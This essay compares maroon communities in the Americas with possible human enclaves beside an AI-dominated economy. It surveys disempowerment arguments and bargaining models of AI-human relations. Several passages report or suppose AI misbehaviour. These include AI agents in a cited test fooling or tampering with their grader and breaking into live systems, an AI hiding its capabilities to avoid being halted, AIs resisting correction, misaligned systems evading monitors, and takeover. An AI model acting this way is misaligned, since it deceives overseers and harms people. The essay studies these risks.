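# Could communities of disempowered humans survive beside a dominant automated economy? Lessons from maroon history

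## Maroon communities and the prospect of human disempowerment

Maroons were people who escaped slavery in the Americas and lived outside colonial control, and the name also covers their descendants in the communities they founded. From the sixteenth century until slavery ended in the nineteenth, maroon communities formed on the fringes of plantation districts from Brazil to Florida, next to colonies that had more people, far more money and regular troops. Some lasted a few months, while others still exist in Suriname, French Guiana, Jamaica, Belize, Colombia and Brazil, according to anthropologist Richard Price's *Maroons and their Communities in the Americas* (Politika, 2018).

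Some researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) fear that people in general could end up in a similarly weak position. They picture a dominant automated economy, in which AI and robots do nearly all production and control most resources, whether humans or AIs direct it. Most people would have little to sell to such an economy and little say in it. Perhaps some of them could survive in an enclave, a community that governs itself on its own territory beside or inside a much stronger economy. Maroon history is relevant to that possibility because it includes many small communities that lived next to powerful neighbours who wanted them gone.

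Nobody seems to have compared maroon communities with disempowered humans at length. Historians have established a good deal about maroons, and writers on AI have built arguments and models about the future, but any connection between the two is an inference. One clear difference is that planters wanted runaways back because the plantations ran on their labour, whereas an automated economy would not need human labour. There would therefore be less reason to hunt people down, but also less reason to bargain with them.

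### Plantations, runaways and maroon communities

The economy of a plantation colony depended on export crops grown by enslaved people. In the Caribbean, these were mostly sugar, followed by coffee and cotton. Such an economy could transform an island within a lifetime. According to deGroot, Christen and Knight, in *Maroon Communities in the Circum-Caribbean*, Antigua had 570 slaves and slightly more white settlers in 1672. By 1708, after sugar arrived, it had some 13,000 slaves and fewer than 3,000 whites. Planters kept importing captives from Africa, and as more arrived, more ran away. Many runaways, especially men, fled within hours or days of landing.

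Historians call running away from slavery marronage. The word goes back to the Spanish *cimarrón*, which colonists on Hispaniola first used for cattle that had taken to the hills, then for escaped American Indian slaves, and by the end of the 1530s mainly for Africans. Marronage covers very different acts. Slipping off to see a partner on the next plantation and coming back within the week was *petit marronage*, which planters generally tolerated. Skilled slaves who spoke the colonial language often fled to a town and passed as free. Most colonies reserved their worst punishments, including amputation and slow death, for people who repeatedly stayed away for long periods.

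deGroot and colleagues reserve the term "Maroon settlement" for a group that forms through individual escapes and then lives autonomously for a relatively long time, so none of these acts by itself makes a maroon community. The range within that definition is still wide, as Price includes both tiny bands that broke up in under a year and powerful states with thousands of members that lasted for generations or, in some cases, centuries.

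At any given time, maroons made up a tiny fraction of the Black population of the Caribbean. Even in Suriname, a Dutch colony with the forest of the Guianas behind it, there were only an estimated 6,000 maroons in 1738, compared with 57,000 slaves.

Seven cases show the range of outcomes. The dates and sizes come from deGroot and colleagues and from Price's survey in Politika. Several of the sizes are colonists' estimates.

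| Community | Place | Dates | Size | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeward Maroons | Cockpit Country, western Jamaica | Began with a slave revolt in 1673; treaty in March 1739 | About 1,000 in 1739, counting the Windward Maroons too | Britain deported the people of Trelawny Town after a war in 1795; Accompong still exists |
| Windward Maroons | Mountains of eastern Jamaica | From the later 1600s; treaty later in 1739 | Part of the 1,000 above | Still exist, centred on Moore Town |
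| Ndyuka (or Djuka) | Interior of Suriname | Distinct group by the early 1700s; treaty in 1760 | Part of the 6,000 Suriname maroons of 1738 | Still exist |
| Saramaka (or Saamaka) | Suriname River | On their land since the late 1600s; treaty in 1762 | About 80,000 in the 1990s | Still exist |
| Palmares | North-eastern Brazil | About a century, until 1694–95 | About 11,000 | A large Portuguese army defeated it |
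| Palenques (fortified settlements) | Highlands of Cuba | 1530s to the end of slavery | Rarely more than 50 people each | Many were short-lived; some sites became small rural towns |
| Le Maniel | Bahoruco mountains, on the French–Spanish border of Hispaniola | Already decades old in the 1780s | About 125 in the 1780s | Refused a French resettlement plan in 1786, then stopped raiding |

Size does not predict which maroon communities survived. Palmares, a federation of villages, had perhaps ten times as many people as all the maroons of Jamaica, and it held off Dutch and then Portuguese expeditions for decades before it fell. Le Maniel had about 125 people and survived decades of French attacks, largely because its people could slip into Spanish territory and wait.

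Treaties correlate with survival much better. All four groups in the table that signed one still exist in some form. deGroot and colleagues also conclude from Cuba, Jamaica, Suriname and St Domingue (the French colony on Hispaniola) that communities that could negotiate useful treaties had far better prospects over several generations. But colonists mostly offered terms to communities they had already tried and failed to destroy. In Suriname, the maroons had formed their clans, divided their land and settled their rules of succession before the main treaties of the 1760s. Seven cases are too few to show whether treaties protected communities or only went to those that were already tough enough to get one.

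### Limits of the record

That difficulty comes partly from who kept the records. Colonial officials usually wrote about maroons because of a raid, a hunt or a negotiation. Gabino De la Rosa Corzo, whose study of Cuba deGroot and colleagues use, identified 62 separate palenques, all from the colonial authorities' papers. deGroot and colleagues are certain that many more escaped discovery, and estimate that there were hundreds over the whole period of slavery. Gabriel Debien similarly found that official letters from Martinique and Guadeloupe mention only the well-established bands that caused serious trouble, generally by damaging crops.

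Historians can find almost no trace of maroon villages that hid well, grew their own food and stole nothing, although the history of such villages would be the most useful to people hoping to live quietly beside an automated economy. Bands that starved or drifted apart in their first months are equally hard to find. Because the quiet villages are missing from the record, fighting and treaty-making look more necessary than they may have been. Survival also looks more likely than it was, since the record omits most early failures.

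Estimates of maroon numbers are also unreliable. One estimate for Hispaniola in 1546 gives more than 7,000 maroons from a slave population of about 30,000, but deGroot and colleagues warn that planters may have greatly inflated it. A colonial government asking its king for soldiers, as Jamaica's did in 1734, had no reason to underestimate maroon numbers. Maroons also used tricks to make their bands look larger. Later planters put the population of Le Maniel in the thousands, but the settlement plan of the 1780s covered 125 people and their leader.

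Evidence about life inside the communities is even thinner for those that died out. Historians know Palmares from soldiers' reports, official papers, some archaeology and the testimony of a captive under torture. The Saramaka, by contrast, have descendants who tell their own history, and Price has compared those accounts with the diaries of Moravian missionaries and the reports of Dutch administrators who lived in Saramaka villages after 1762. Kenneth Bilby has combined oral and archival sources in a similar way for Jamaica. This is the best evidence available, but it comes almost entirely from communities that lasted. Historians can therefore use it to identify what the survivors in Suriname and Jamaica had in common, but not to determine how many other communities had the same things and died out anyway.

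### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Archives document maroon communities, but there are only arguments about the prospect of human disempowerment by AI. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in work, government and culture, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), and the International Conference on Machine Learning published a version that year as *Position* (2025). By October 2026 the idea had reached American network news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

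Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human wants fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. They give two reasons why these systems serve people. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second is that the systems cannot run without human work and thought, so a state or firm that treats people badly enough harms itself. They argue that this dependence is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, told 80,000 Hours, which interviews researchers on AI risk: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth.

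The plantation colony is an awkward case for this premise. Slaves in Jamaica and Suriname lived in terrible conditions even though planters depended on their labour. That dependence protected them very little, because planters could force them to work and could buy replacements. The premise seems to hold only for people who can refuse to provide what others need from them, or can leave. Kulveit and colleagues grant that societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while still depending on people. But they claim that this dependence left people some influence even then, and that systems which failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. Maroons fit this weaker version, because running away withheld their labour and hurt the colonists badly.

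If AI does both the work and the thinking better and more cheaply than people, institutions will no longer depend on people, and people's ability to deliberately steer those institutions will weaken too. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens.

Economists commonly object that comparative advantage will always leave some work worth paying a person to do at some wage. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but answers that the trouble of employing people can exceed what they add, much as firms would not want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. Competition also pushes employers to replace people with machines. Everybody might prefer human surgeons in the abstract, but once machines operate more safely, a hospital that insists on a human looks reckless. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist such pressure to lose their places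 to those who give in.

Existing incentives that are bad for people would get stronger at the same time. Duvenaud's example is clickbait, which the market rewards even though many viewers regret watching it and many producers know it is bad. Giving each producer a loyal AI would only make the clickbait more effective.

On this account, the process is hard to stop because losses in one system spread to the others. A government might pass laws to protect human jobs, but the companies that profit from replacing people would then have the motive and the money to influence the government and public opinion, and success would bring them more money. The process ends with people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Duvenaud thinks this could happen even if every AI faithfully served the person or group operating it.

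### Whether people would let it happen

The natural reply is that people would notice and stop it. Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, gives the fullest version of this reply in *Why do we need social singularity?*. His general charge is technological determinism, the habit of treating technology as the cause of change and society as what it changes. Every feedback loop in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues makes matters worse, and he sees no reason to rule out loops that would make them better.

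Jedlička sees many examples of resistance in history. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers whom AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues barely consider revolt and assume that an AI-equipped security force would contain one. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, since the European Union, China and the United States have incompatible institutions and will adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. Finally, he thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off a social upheaval, the "social singularity" of his title, large enough to redirect AI development before the technology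 arrives.

All of this counts heavily against a smooth decline, and Duvenaud does not really expect one either. He thinks it most likely that people will lose influence gradually until much of the military is automated or they have lost touch with how the state works, and that a coup or something like it will then quickly take away the influence they have left.

It is less clear whether the critique changes the predicted outcome. Jedlička allows that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before anything interrupts them. His examples also have a weakness he does not dwell on. The screenwriters had leverage, meaning something they could withhold or harm they could inflict, because studios needed scripts. The machine-breakers had less, and he concedes that their direct effect was often short-lived. If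 resistance draws much of its force from work that people can refuse to do, it is strongest now and weakens with each job that AI takes over. A government with an automated army would also not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire.

Differences between countries may not help as much as he hopes. 80,000 Hours suggested to Duvenaud that a government could share nothing with its people and stay just as strong militarily. Duvenaud went further, saying that countries that kept their citizens meaningfully involved would probably be at a disadvantage, though nobody can test that yet. He also compares the problem to an approaching world war, where everyone can see it coming and trying to prevent it can make it worse. Citizens with good AI advisers might coordinate better than those of 1914 did, and Duvenaud calls such advisers the biggest reason for hope. But he doubts that governments would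 let the public have AIs capable of organising effectively against them.

Jedlička is probably right that the path to human disempowerment would be rough and uneven, but no one has yet made the case that resistance would eventually win. Unevenness could still matter a great deal to an enclave's survival. Le Maniel lasted as long as it did in large part because it lay on the frontier between two rival empires.

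### What people would lose, and what a community can keep

In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but have no real influence over where the economy or the state is going. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot secure the means of life, because the land, energy and materials they need go to more profitable uses. Kulveit and colleagues note that keeping people flourishing takes a large share of the world's resources, and warn that disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction.

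*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers a humanity that is numerous and prosperous but has lost its influence over the direction of civilisation. It defines this loss as an existential catastrophe only if people also permanently lose every realistic means of regaining that influence. AI doing jobs that people used to do is not enough to meet this definition.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises a finer division from Bales (2024). Bales separates domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people, from incapacitation, in which they undermine people's ability to get what they want, and disenfranchisement, in which they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Enslaved people suffered close equivalents of all three at once. A maroon community freed its members from direct domination but gave them no more say than before in what the colony as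 a whole did. Relative disempowerment is mostly disenfranchisement, which an enclave could not cure for humanity. Its members would have the narrower hope of surviving and running their own affairs.

Survival and autonomy are separate hopes. Survival means that a community continues to exist over generations, regardless of how free it is. Autonomy means that it has the power to make and enforce its own rules on its own territory.

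By 1744, five years after the treaties with the British, Jamaica's maroon towns were safer than they had been in decades but had lost much of their power to govern themselves. The treaties recognised the maroons as free and gave them land, and births rose with the relief from constant war. But the British also reserved the right to appoint headmen and took away the headmen's power to impose the death penalty, which leaders such as Cudjoe of the Leeward Maroons had relied on to keep order. Further laws steadily widened the powers of the white superintendents who lived in the towns. In 1744 the government formed the maroons into military companies, which put them under Jamaican military regulations.

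The situation in Cuba was closer to the reverse. The people of a palenque elected a captain with absolute command, and no governor had a say in it. But nearly all of them were men. A site might stay in use for decades while its inhabitants came and went, and hardly any palenque lasted as the same community from one generation to the next.

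## When a stronger party has reason to leave a weaker one alone

Jamaica's colonial government fought the maroons for decades before it offered them terms in 1739. A stronger party that stops trying to destroy a weaker one, or never starts, usually has at least one of four reasons:

- It needs something the weaker party supplies.
- It fears what an attack would cost.
- It does not want anything the weaker party holds.
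- It cares what happens to the people on the other side.

Most of the conditions that helped maroon communities last worked through one or two of these reasons. Trade works through need, and so does co-optation, in which a community or its leaders serve the stronger side in return for privileges. Armed deterrence works through fear. Remote land was often useless for sugar and hard for soldiers to cross, so planters had less interest in taking it and stood to lose more if they tried. A colony with a rival empire next door could use maroons as allies and had reason to fear them as enemies. People who can flee or stop producing can withhold something the stronger side needs. A treaty records a bargain that need or fear has already made worthwhile and adds no reason of its own, although breaking it may harm the side that does so. Goodwill depends on care, and nothing in the histories of Palmares,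 Le Maniel or the Jamaican towns suggests that colonists spared a community out of concern for its members.

Any of these reasons can disappear. The stronger side stops needing the weaker one when it finds a substitute and stops fearing it when it finds an easy way to attack, and land that nobody wanted can become valuable. A dominant automated economy might bring all three changes at once, which would leave the stronger side's care for the weaker one as the only protection.

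### Mohseni's bargaining model

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models this reasoning as a game between the human population and the AI population. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Some economists and heads of AI companies hope that people and AI will keep needing each other, and that this will keep the relationship good for people whatever the AI's goals are. Mohseni tests whether that hope holds when AI is far more capable than humans. The AI's "preferences" in the model are only a summary of what AI systems reliably do, not a claim about their inner states.

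The two parties divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The split depends on six other quantities:

- Capability (κ) is how much the AI produces towards its own goal from each unit of resources.
- Independence (θ) is the share of its full output that the AI could produce without human help, from 0 to 1. To get the rest, the AI must leave humans a minimum share that keeps their labour and institutions going.
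- Alignment (α) is the weight the AI puts on human welfare, from 0 to 1. The remaining weight goes to its own output.
- The AI's cost of conflict (γ) is what it would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output.
- The human cost of conflict (δ) is the fraction of their pre-AI welfare that humans would lose if bargaining failed.
- Bargaining power (p) covers everything else that helps the AI get its way, such as patience and speed.

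In the model, need is therefore 1 − θ, fear is γ and care is α. An AI that wanted nothing humans hold would take nothing from them when bargaining failed, so δ would be zero.

Mohseni models human welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources humans hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Each extra unit of resources helps people less than the one before. Before AI, humans held all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI technology raises s, so people can reach the same welfare with a smaller share.

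Bargaining theory predicts that a party will accept any deal that beats its disagreement point, which is what it would have if bargaining failed. That can be much less than it had before the parties met. Someone who hands a wallet to a mugger is better off than if they had been shot, but worse off than if they had never met the mugger. The Leeward Maroons faced a similar choice in 1739, because the alternative to a treaty was more war, not being left alone in Cockpit Country. The treaty could be well worth signing even though it took away some of the headmen's powers.

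In the model, the human disagreement point, meaning the welfare humans get if the two sides fail to agree, is (1 − δ) times 0.63. Here 0.63 is humans' old welfare and δ is the share of it that conflict would cost them. The agreement maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points, with each gain weighted by that side's bargaining power. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, an AI that does not care about people gives them only enough to keep them working, or enough to match their disagreement point if that is higher. If conflict would cost humans half their old welfare, they could end up with about 0.32, even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

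This fits the plantation, where being needed did little for enslaved workers. Mohseni's computer runs support the same conclusion. Across 16,384 combinations of parameter values, a deal could have left both sides better off than they would be without each other in 62 per cent, but an uncaring AI agreed to one in only 37 per cent. Bargaining power explains the difference. The percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

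### A worked example

Suppose that s is 5. People regain their old welfare when 5x equals 1, so they need a share of 0.2.

Suppose an AI has a capability of 10 and does not care about people at all. If its independence (θ) is 0.5, it can produce 5 units alone. If it leaves humans a 0.3 share of resources (x), it gets their cooperation and produces 7, so both sides gain. If its independence is 0.9, it can produce 9 units alone, and leaving humans even 0.2 would cut that to 8. The AI gains from cooperation only while 1 − x is greater than θ. If sustaining human labour takes a fifth of resources, exchange alone can protect human welfare only while independence is below 0.8. Capability makes no difference, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison.

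The ability to do damage gives humans more leverage. The AI will then accept leaving them any share up to 1 − θ + γ, as long as the share also covers what sustains their labour. Once the AI is fully independent, people must be able to destroy more than a fifth of its output for peace to hold. Destroying 4 units would remove 40 per cent of the output of an AI with a capability of 10, but only 4 per cent for one with a capability of 100. Mohseni would not call a peace that rests on this threat alone a mutualism, because the AI would do better without humans, but an enclave might still be content with it.

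Suppose the AI is fully independent and has nothing to fear. Leaving humans a share of 0.2 reduces its output by 0.2κ and gives them welfare of 0.63. An AI with a capability of 10 will do this only if it weighs human welfare at least 3.2 times as heavily as its own output, which requires an alignment of at least 0.76. At a capability of 100, it must weigh human welfare at least 32 times as heavily, which requires an alignment of at least 0.97. These minimums hold however the two sides divide the gains. The last column of the table gives the exact requirement when the AI has all the bargaining power.

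| Capability (κ) | Human productivity (s) | Share humans need | Minimum alignment | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

If human productivity s grows in proportion to capability κ, the requirement stays constant, at 0.76 when s is half of κ and at 0.61 when the two are equal. As Mohseni warns, the exact figures mean little because they depend on the units used to measure human welfare and AI output. The upward trend at a fixed s holds in any units.

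Mohseni asks what would keep humanity as well off as before AI, but an enclave could survive on much less. If people would settle for a tenth of their old welfare, then with s at 5 they would need only 1.3 per cent of resources. Against a fully independent AI, they would need to threaten just over 1.3 per cent of its output instead of 20 per cent. At a capability of 100, however, the alignment they need falls only from 0.97 to 0.95, because an AI that cares too little to leave people a fifth of everything generally cares too little to leave them anything. The figures for the lower welfare level extend Mohseni's arithmetic and are not the paper's own results. Modest demands therefore seem to help a community that can threaten the AI's output much more than one that depends on its goodwill.

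### Who keeps leverage, and for how long

Being needed as a group does not protect people who can replace one another. Suppose the AI needs something that several identical groups of humans can supply. If one group asks for more than its disagreement point (what it would get without a deal), another can undercut it and still come out ahead. The price falls until every group gets only that much, however badly the AI needs what they sell. Planters had the same advantage over enslaved workers as long as they could buy more captives.

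Suppliers keep their leverage only if they cannot be undercut. In one of Mohseni's examples, a group with 5 per cent of the population controls an input that the AI depends on, such as computing. This group stays above its pre-AI welfare without any care from the AI until independence passes 0.92. When independence is 0.5, everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs. The gap comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If they matched the small group on both measures, they would need no alignment at 0.5 either. The lesson for an enclave is that it needs to control something unique to have a hold over the buyer, though this also gives the buyer a motive to seize it.

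People could try to secure good terms while they still have leverage, but a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to honour them later. In a two-period version of the model, humans may stop AI development even when both sides would gain from continuing, because they expect worse terms afterwards. They also need to know when to stop, but if they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI gains by hiding its abilities, whether or not it is aligned.

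Care has a weakness too, because an AI that cares about people gives up resources to them. Suppose that aligned AI systems leave people a fifth of what they have and misaligned ones leave nothing. If systems multiply in proportion to what they keep, the misaligned ones spread unless penalties take at least a fifth of their resources on average. Monitors that catch half of the misaligned systems and confiscate half of what those systems have would take 25 per cent on average, which is enough. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned systems spread. With these numbers, the misaligned systems take over once they make up more than a fifth of the population.

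*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a partly similar conclusion from a different model. Copies of an AI share the same software and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit all of them. If people put more effort into restoring the systems that have helped them, then helping people works as insurance, and competition among AIs can favour it. The effect disappears once AIs can restore themselves well enough. People may also stop favouring helpful systems, because judging AI behaviour takes work and everyone shares the benefit.

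Being needed protects humans somewhat more in this model than in Mohseni's. As long as AIs cannot restore themselves, they become more exposed to failures as the human population shrinks. The number of AIs then falls and they do less harm, which keeps the human population from reaching zero. Lo and Zhao find that this holds even when AIs are not aligned enough for the human population to grow.

### Whether an AI would always want more

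Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable, and that the damage people can do will shrink relative to its output. Both assumptions could be wrong. For example, new tasks for people might keep appearing, so AI might continue to depend on people.

The most doubtful assumption is that AI goals are insatiable, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to an AI, relative to their value to people, as its capability grows. The claim that the required alignment approaches 1 depends on this assumption. When Mohseni reran the model without this growth in value, the median alignment required fell from 0.98 to 0.51 in cases where independence, bargaining power and the harm to humans from conflict were all high. The AI usually still needed to care about people to some degree, but near-perfect alignment was never necessary.

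In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI with many goals would want everything that is left if even one of those goals could never be fully satisfied. Even an AI whose only goal was to paint one car red could use more resources to check that the car was red and to build defences around it.

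Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that although power helps with most goals, it does not follow that most agents would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI could be slightly misaligned, perhaps by caring too much about whether people drink green tea, without being dangerous.

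This is a good reason not to treat insatiable goals as certain. Thorstad's evidence that AIs will have suitable scruples is weaker. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But what a model says in a conversation may differ from what it does during a task. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which some 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The test shows AI agents overriding other people's interests for the sake of a narrow task, though it doesn't show that their goals are insatiable.

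*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes a middle position. It finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but argues that the idea often predicts little, because without knowing an agent's goals there may be no way to say which of its options gives it more power. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. An AI in charge of a dominant automated economy might be such an agent, so Thorstad's doubts are least reassuring in the situation an enclave would actually face.

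Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the last. Such an AI would take a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, so a modest payment, perhaps as little as ten cents a day, could persuade it not to gamble on a rebellion. According to the paper's own summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, though, this approach fails once an AI is nearly certain to win, because rebellion is then no longer a gamble.

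Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) has a similar limit. Developers could satisfy some unintended AI desires, such as a desire for high scores from a grader, at almost no cost. But according to the post, the risk of takeover would still be high once AIs with such desires are vastly more powerful than humanity. Both proposals could give people more time while they still have leverage, but they offer little to a community that has already lost it.

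### Cheap to keep, easy to ignore

Even an AI that always wants more might not find it worthwhile to dispossess people. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues that a sufficiently advanced AI could keep humans happy using a negligible share of its resources, and could get better ones in space. If even selfish humans set aside vast tracts of land for conservation, a superintelligence should be able to spare some land for people.

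Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, accepts that a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing Earth, which intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77. But Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it, and the smallness of the sum gives him no reason to. Conservation supports this reply better than it supports the argument that a stronger party will spare a weaker one because doing so takes little, since people create nature reserves because some of them care about wildlife. Even caring may not be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people actively try to protect them. Few people wish chimpanzees any harm, but people want their land and timber.

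Mohseni responds in much the same way to the argument that people would take little to satisfy. Economic growth shrinks the share of output needed to satisfy them, but an AI that does not need, fear or care about people still loses a little output on everything it leaves them. Growth does reduce the alignment needed, as the lower rows of the table show, but only up to a point, because people need food, land and energy, and technology cannot shrink those needs forever. Satisfying people who also want to be able to correct the AI would require it to give up more, since an AI with any goal of its own has a reason to resist correction.

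A different argument is that AIs will ignore people. Barnett (2024), in a comment under *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post in favour of legal rights for AIs, argues that hunter-gatherers almost never get in the way of a modern person's goals because they control so little. A weaker group is easier to harm, but there is also less to gain from harming it. Barnett considers the objection that people might fare more like wild animals, which die when someone clears a forest for unrelated reasons. He expects people to do better because they can negotiate and make agreements. AIs may also adopt norms that protect weaker agents, since each of them could one day be weak beside a more advanced AI.

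Mohseni agrees that an AI that can get everything it wants without touching what people have would leave them no worse off. The AI would not need to be friendly. But people could lose a great deal without being attacked if an AI outbids them for the resources they live on, as in the absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that even an AI with limited wants would start out on Earth, and might use up the planet while pursuing them. It might also see people as a threat, because they could build a rival AI. A small farming community would have trouble doing that, so Barnett's argument fits an enclave better than humanity as a whole. It works best for people living on land nobody else wants.

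### Wanted for their labour

Planters had reason to pursue a maroon community even if it hid well and stole nothing. They wanted its members back as workers, and its survival showed the people still on the plantations that escape could work. An automated economy would have neither reason to search for people who had left it, which improves an enclave's chances of survival.

A stronger party that doesn't need people's labour also has one less reason to compromise with them. The maroons' own labour probably gave them little bargaining power, because they were so few compared with the people still enslaved. But the plantations depended on those people, who might also run away, and on crops that maroons could raid. Peace was worth concessions because it protected both. Robots would not run off to join an enclave, so its existence would do the automated economy little harm and an agreement with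 it would bring little benefit. An enclave could still threaten sabotage, but fear of that would be its only source of bargaining power.

A population can decline sharply without anyone pursuing it. Mohseni notes that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Their owners could simply stop breeding and feeding animals they no longer used. Unlike horses, which relied on their owners for food and land, a community that grows its own food on land it can keep does not depend on the stronger party for either.

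## Remote land and self-sufficiency

A community needs a place where it can live without the stronger party. deGroot and colleagues put this condition ahead of all the others for maroons. A band had to reach land remote and defensible enough to discourage pursuit, but not so remote that the band couldn't support itself. It needed fields and hunting grounds, enough women and men aged 15 to 45 to raise children, and some way to get goods it could not make. These needs conflicted, because a village close to the plantations could easily get tools, information and new members but was also easier for soldiers to find.

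### Mountains, forests and sugar

The Caribbean and the Guianas offer a fairly good test because their colonies had similar economies on very different land. The histories in the table come from deGroot and colleagues.

| Colony | Where maroons hid | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Barbados | Caves, gullies and shrinking woods | Sugar arrived in the 1640s and came to cover 70 per cent of the island; the militia could patrol the rest |
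| St Kitts | Forest on the upper slopes of an island of 68 square miles | Planters caught almost all runaways |
| Antigua | Shekerley Mountains | Colonists routed a fortified camp of 20 houses after a scare about a revolt in 1687 |
| St Thomas | Sea cliffs and caves | Hunts began by the 1720s, and the natural forest was gone by the 1730s |
| St Croix | Maronbjerg, or "Maroon Mountain" | Forest clearing had made it unsafe by the 1760s |
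| Dominica | Mountainous interior | Maroons fought for decades until 559 surrendered in 1814 |
| Jamaica | Cockpit Country and the eastern mountains | Treaties in 1739; communities still exist |
| Suriname | Rainforest stretching south from the coast | Treaties in the 1760s; communities still exist |
| British Guiana | The same rainforest | Planters had greatly reduced maroon numbers by about 1800 |

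On Barbados, St Thomas and St Croix, planters cleared the forest to grow sugar, which left runaways with less cover and the militia with less ground to search. After that, people who wanted to escape for good mostly left by boat. On St Thomas, a few runaways built huts among the tall canes, which hid them for about six months until the harvest.

Jamaica was a sugar colony too, but it is about sixty times the size of St Kitts, and much of its interior was no use for cane. Price notes in Politika that Cockpit Country, a maze of canyons and limestone sinkholes, has little water or good soil. That made life hard for the maroons but gave planters little reason to clear the land. In Suriname, a village under attack could move further into the forest, and villagers often prepared new plots in advance. When scouts warned of soldiers, they dug up what crops they could, carried them off in baskets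 and replanted them.

The Guianas also show that difficult terrain was not enough to protect maroons. Planters in British Guiana paid Amerindians 300 guilders for the right hand of each dead maroon, and a similar scheme destroyed a community near Cayenne in French Guiana. On Dominica, captured maroons led the British to hideouts and gardens in exchange for their own freedom. Terrain gave much less protection against people who knew it than against strangers. The comparison with Suriname is imperfect because British Guiana had far fewer slaves and so fewer potential maroons, but it is hard to attribute the different outcomes to the forest.

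### What hiding cost in Cuba

The people of Cuba's palenques made themselves hard to find. In 1830 Commander Antonio de León led an attack on Bumba, a palenque near Santiago de Cuba. He reported that the huts were too low to see over the bushes and so far apart that his men could surprise only two or three at a time. Each hut had two doors. His men had to cross a ditch full of sharpened sticks and follow narrow, winding paths up a steep hill to reach the huts. The residents walked along river beds to avoid leaving tracks and took roundabout routes to confuse the hunters' dogs.

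In *Runaway Slave Settlements in Cuba* (2004), La Rosa Corzo argues that palenques were fewer and smaller than earlier scholars believed, and that their residents often preferred running to fighting. They chose sites close to other shelters so they could leave quickly, as Santamaría García's review of the book (2007) notes. This worked well for individuals, since official reports of attacks very rarely mention the capture of more than three people at once.

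It worked much less well for communities. An average palenque had 10 to 30 huts, usually with no more than two people in each. A newcomer might have to stay nearby for two years so that he could not give away its location. Nearly everyone was male, and raiding parties looked for women on the plantations, sometimes taking them by force.

The shortage of women mattered more than the small numbers did. In a band of 50 adults, each woman must raise two children to adulthood to replace the band if 25 of the adults are women, but ten if only five are. A band that cannot replace itself this way must keep finding recruits. La Rosa Corzo found that most residents of the eastern palenques came from nearby. Those palenques began to disappear before abolition, as most of the area's sugar mills closed. Santamaría García links their disappearance to the closures, and a shrinking supply of local runaways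 would explain why.

Communities with women could be choosier about newcomers. Cudjoe of the Leeward Maroons sent newcomers away if there were too many or if they would not accept his rule. deGroot and colleagues conclude that maroon societies with women had a much better record of long-term survival. An enclave would probably also have to rely on births, especially if the outside economy kept people comfortable enough that few wanted to leave it.

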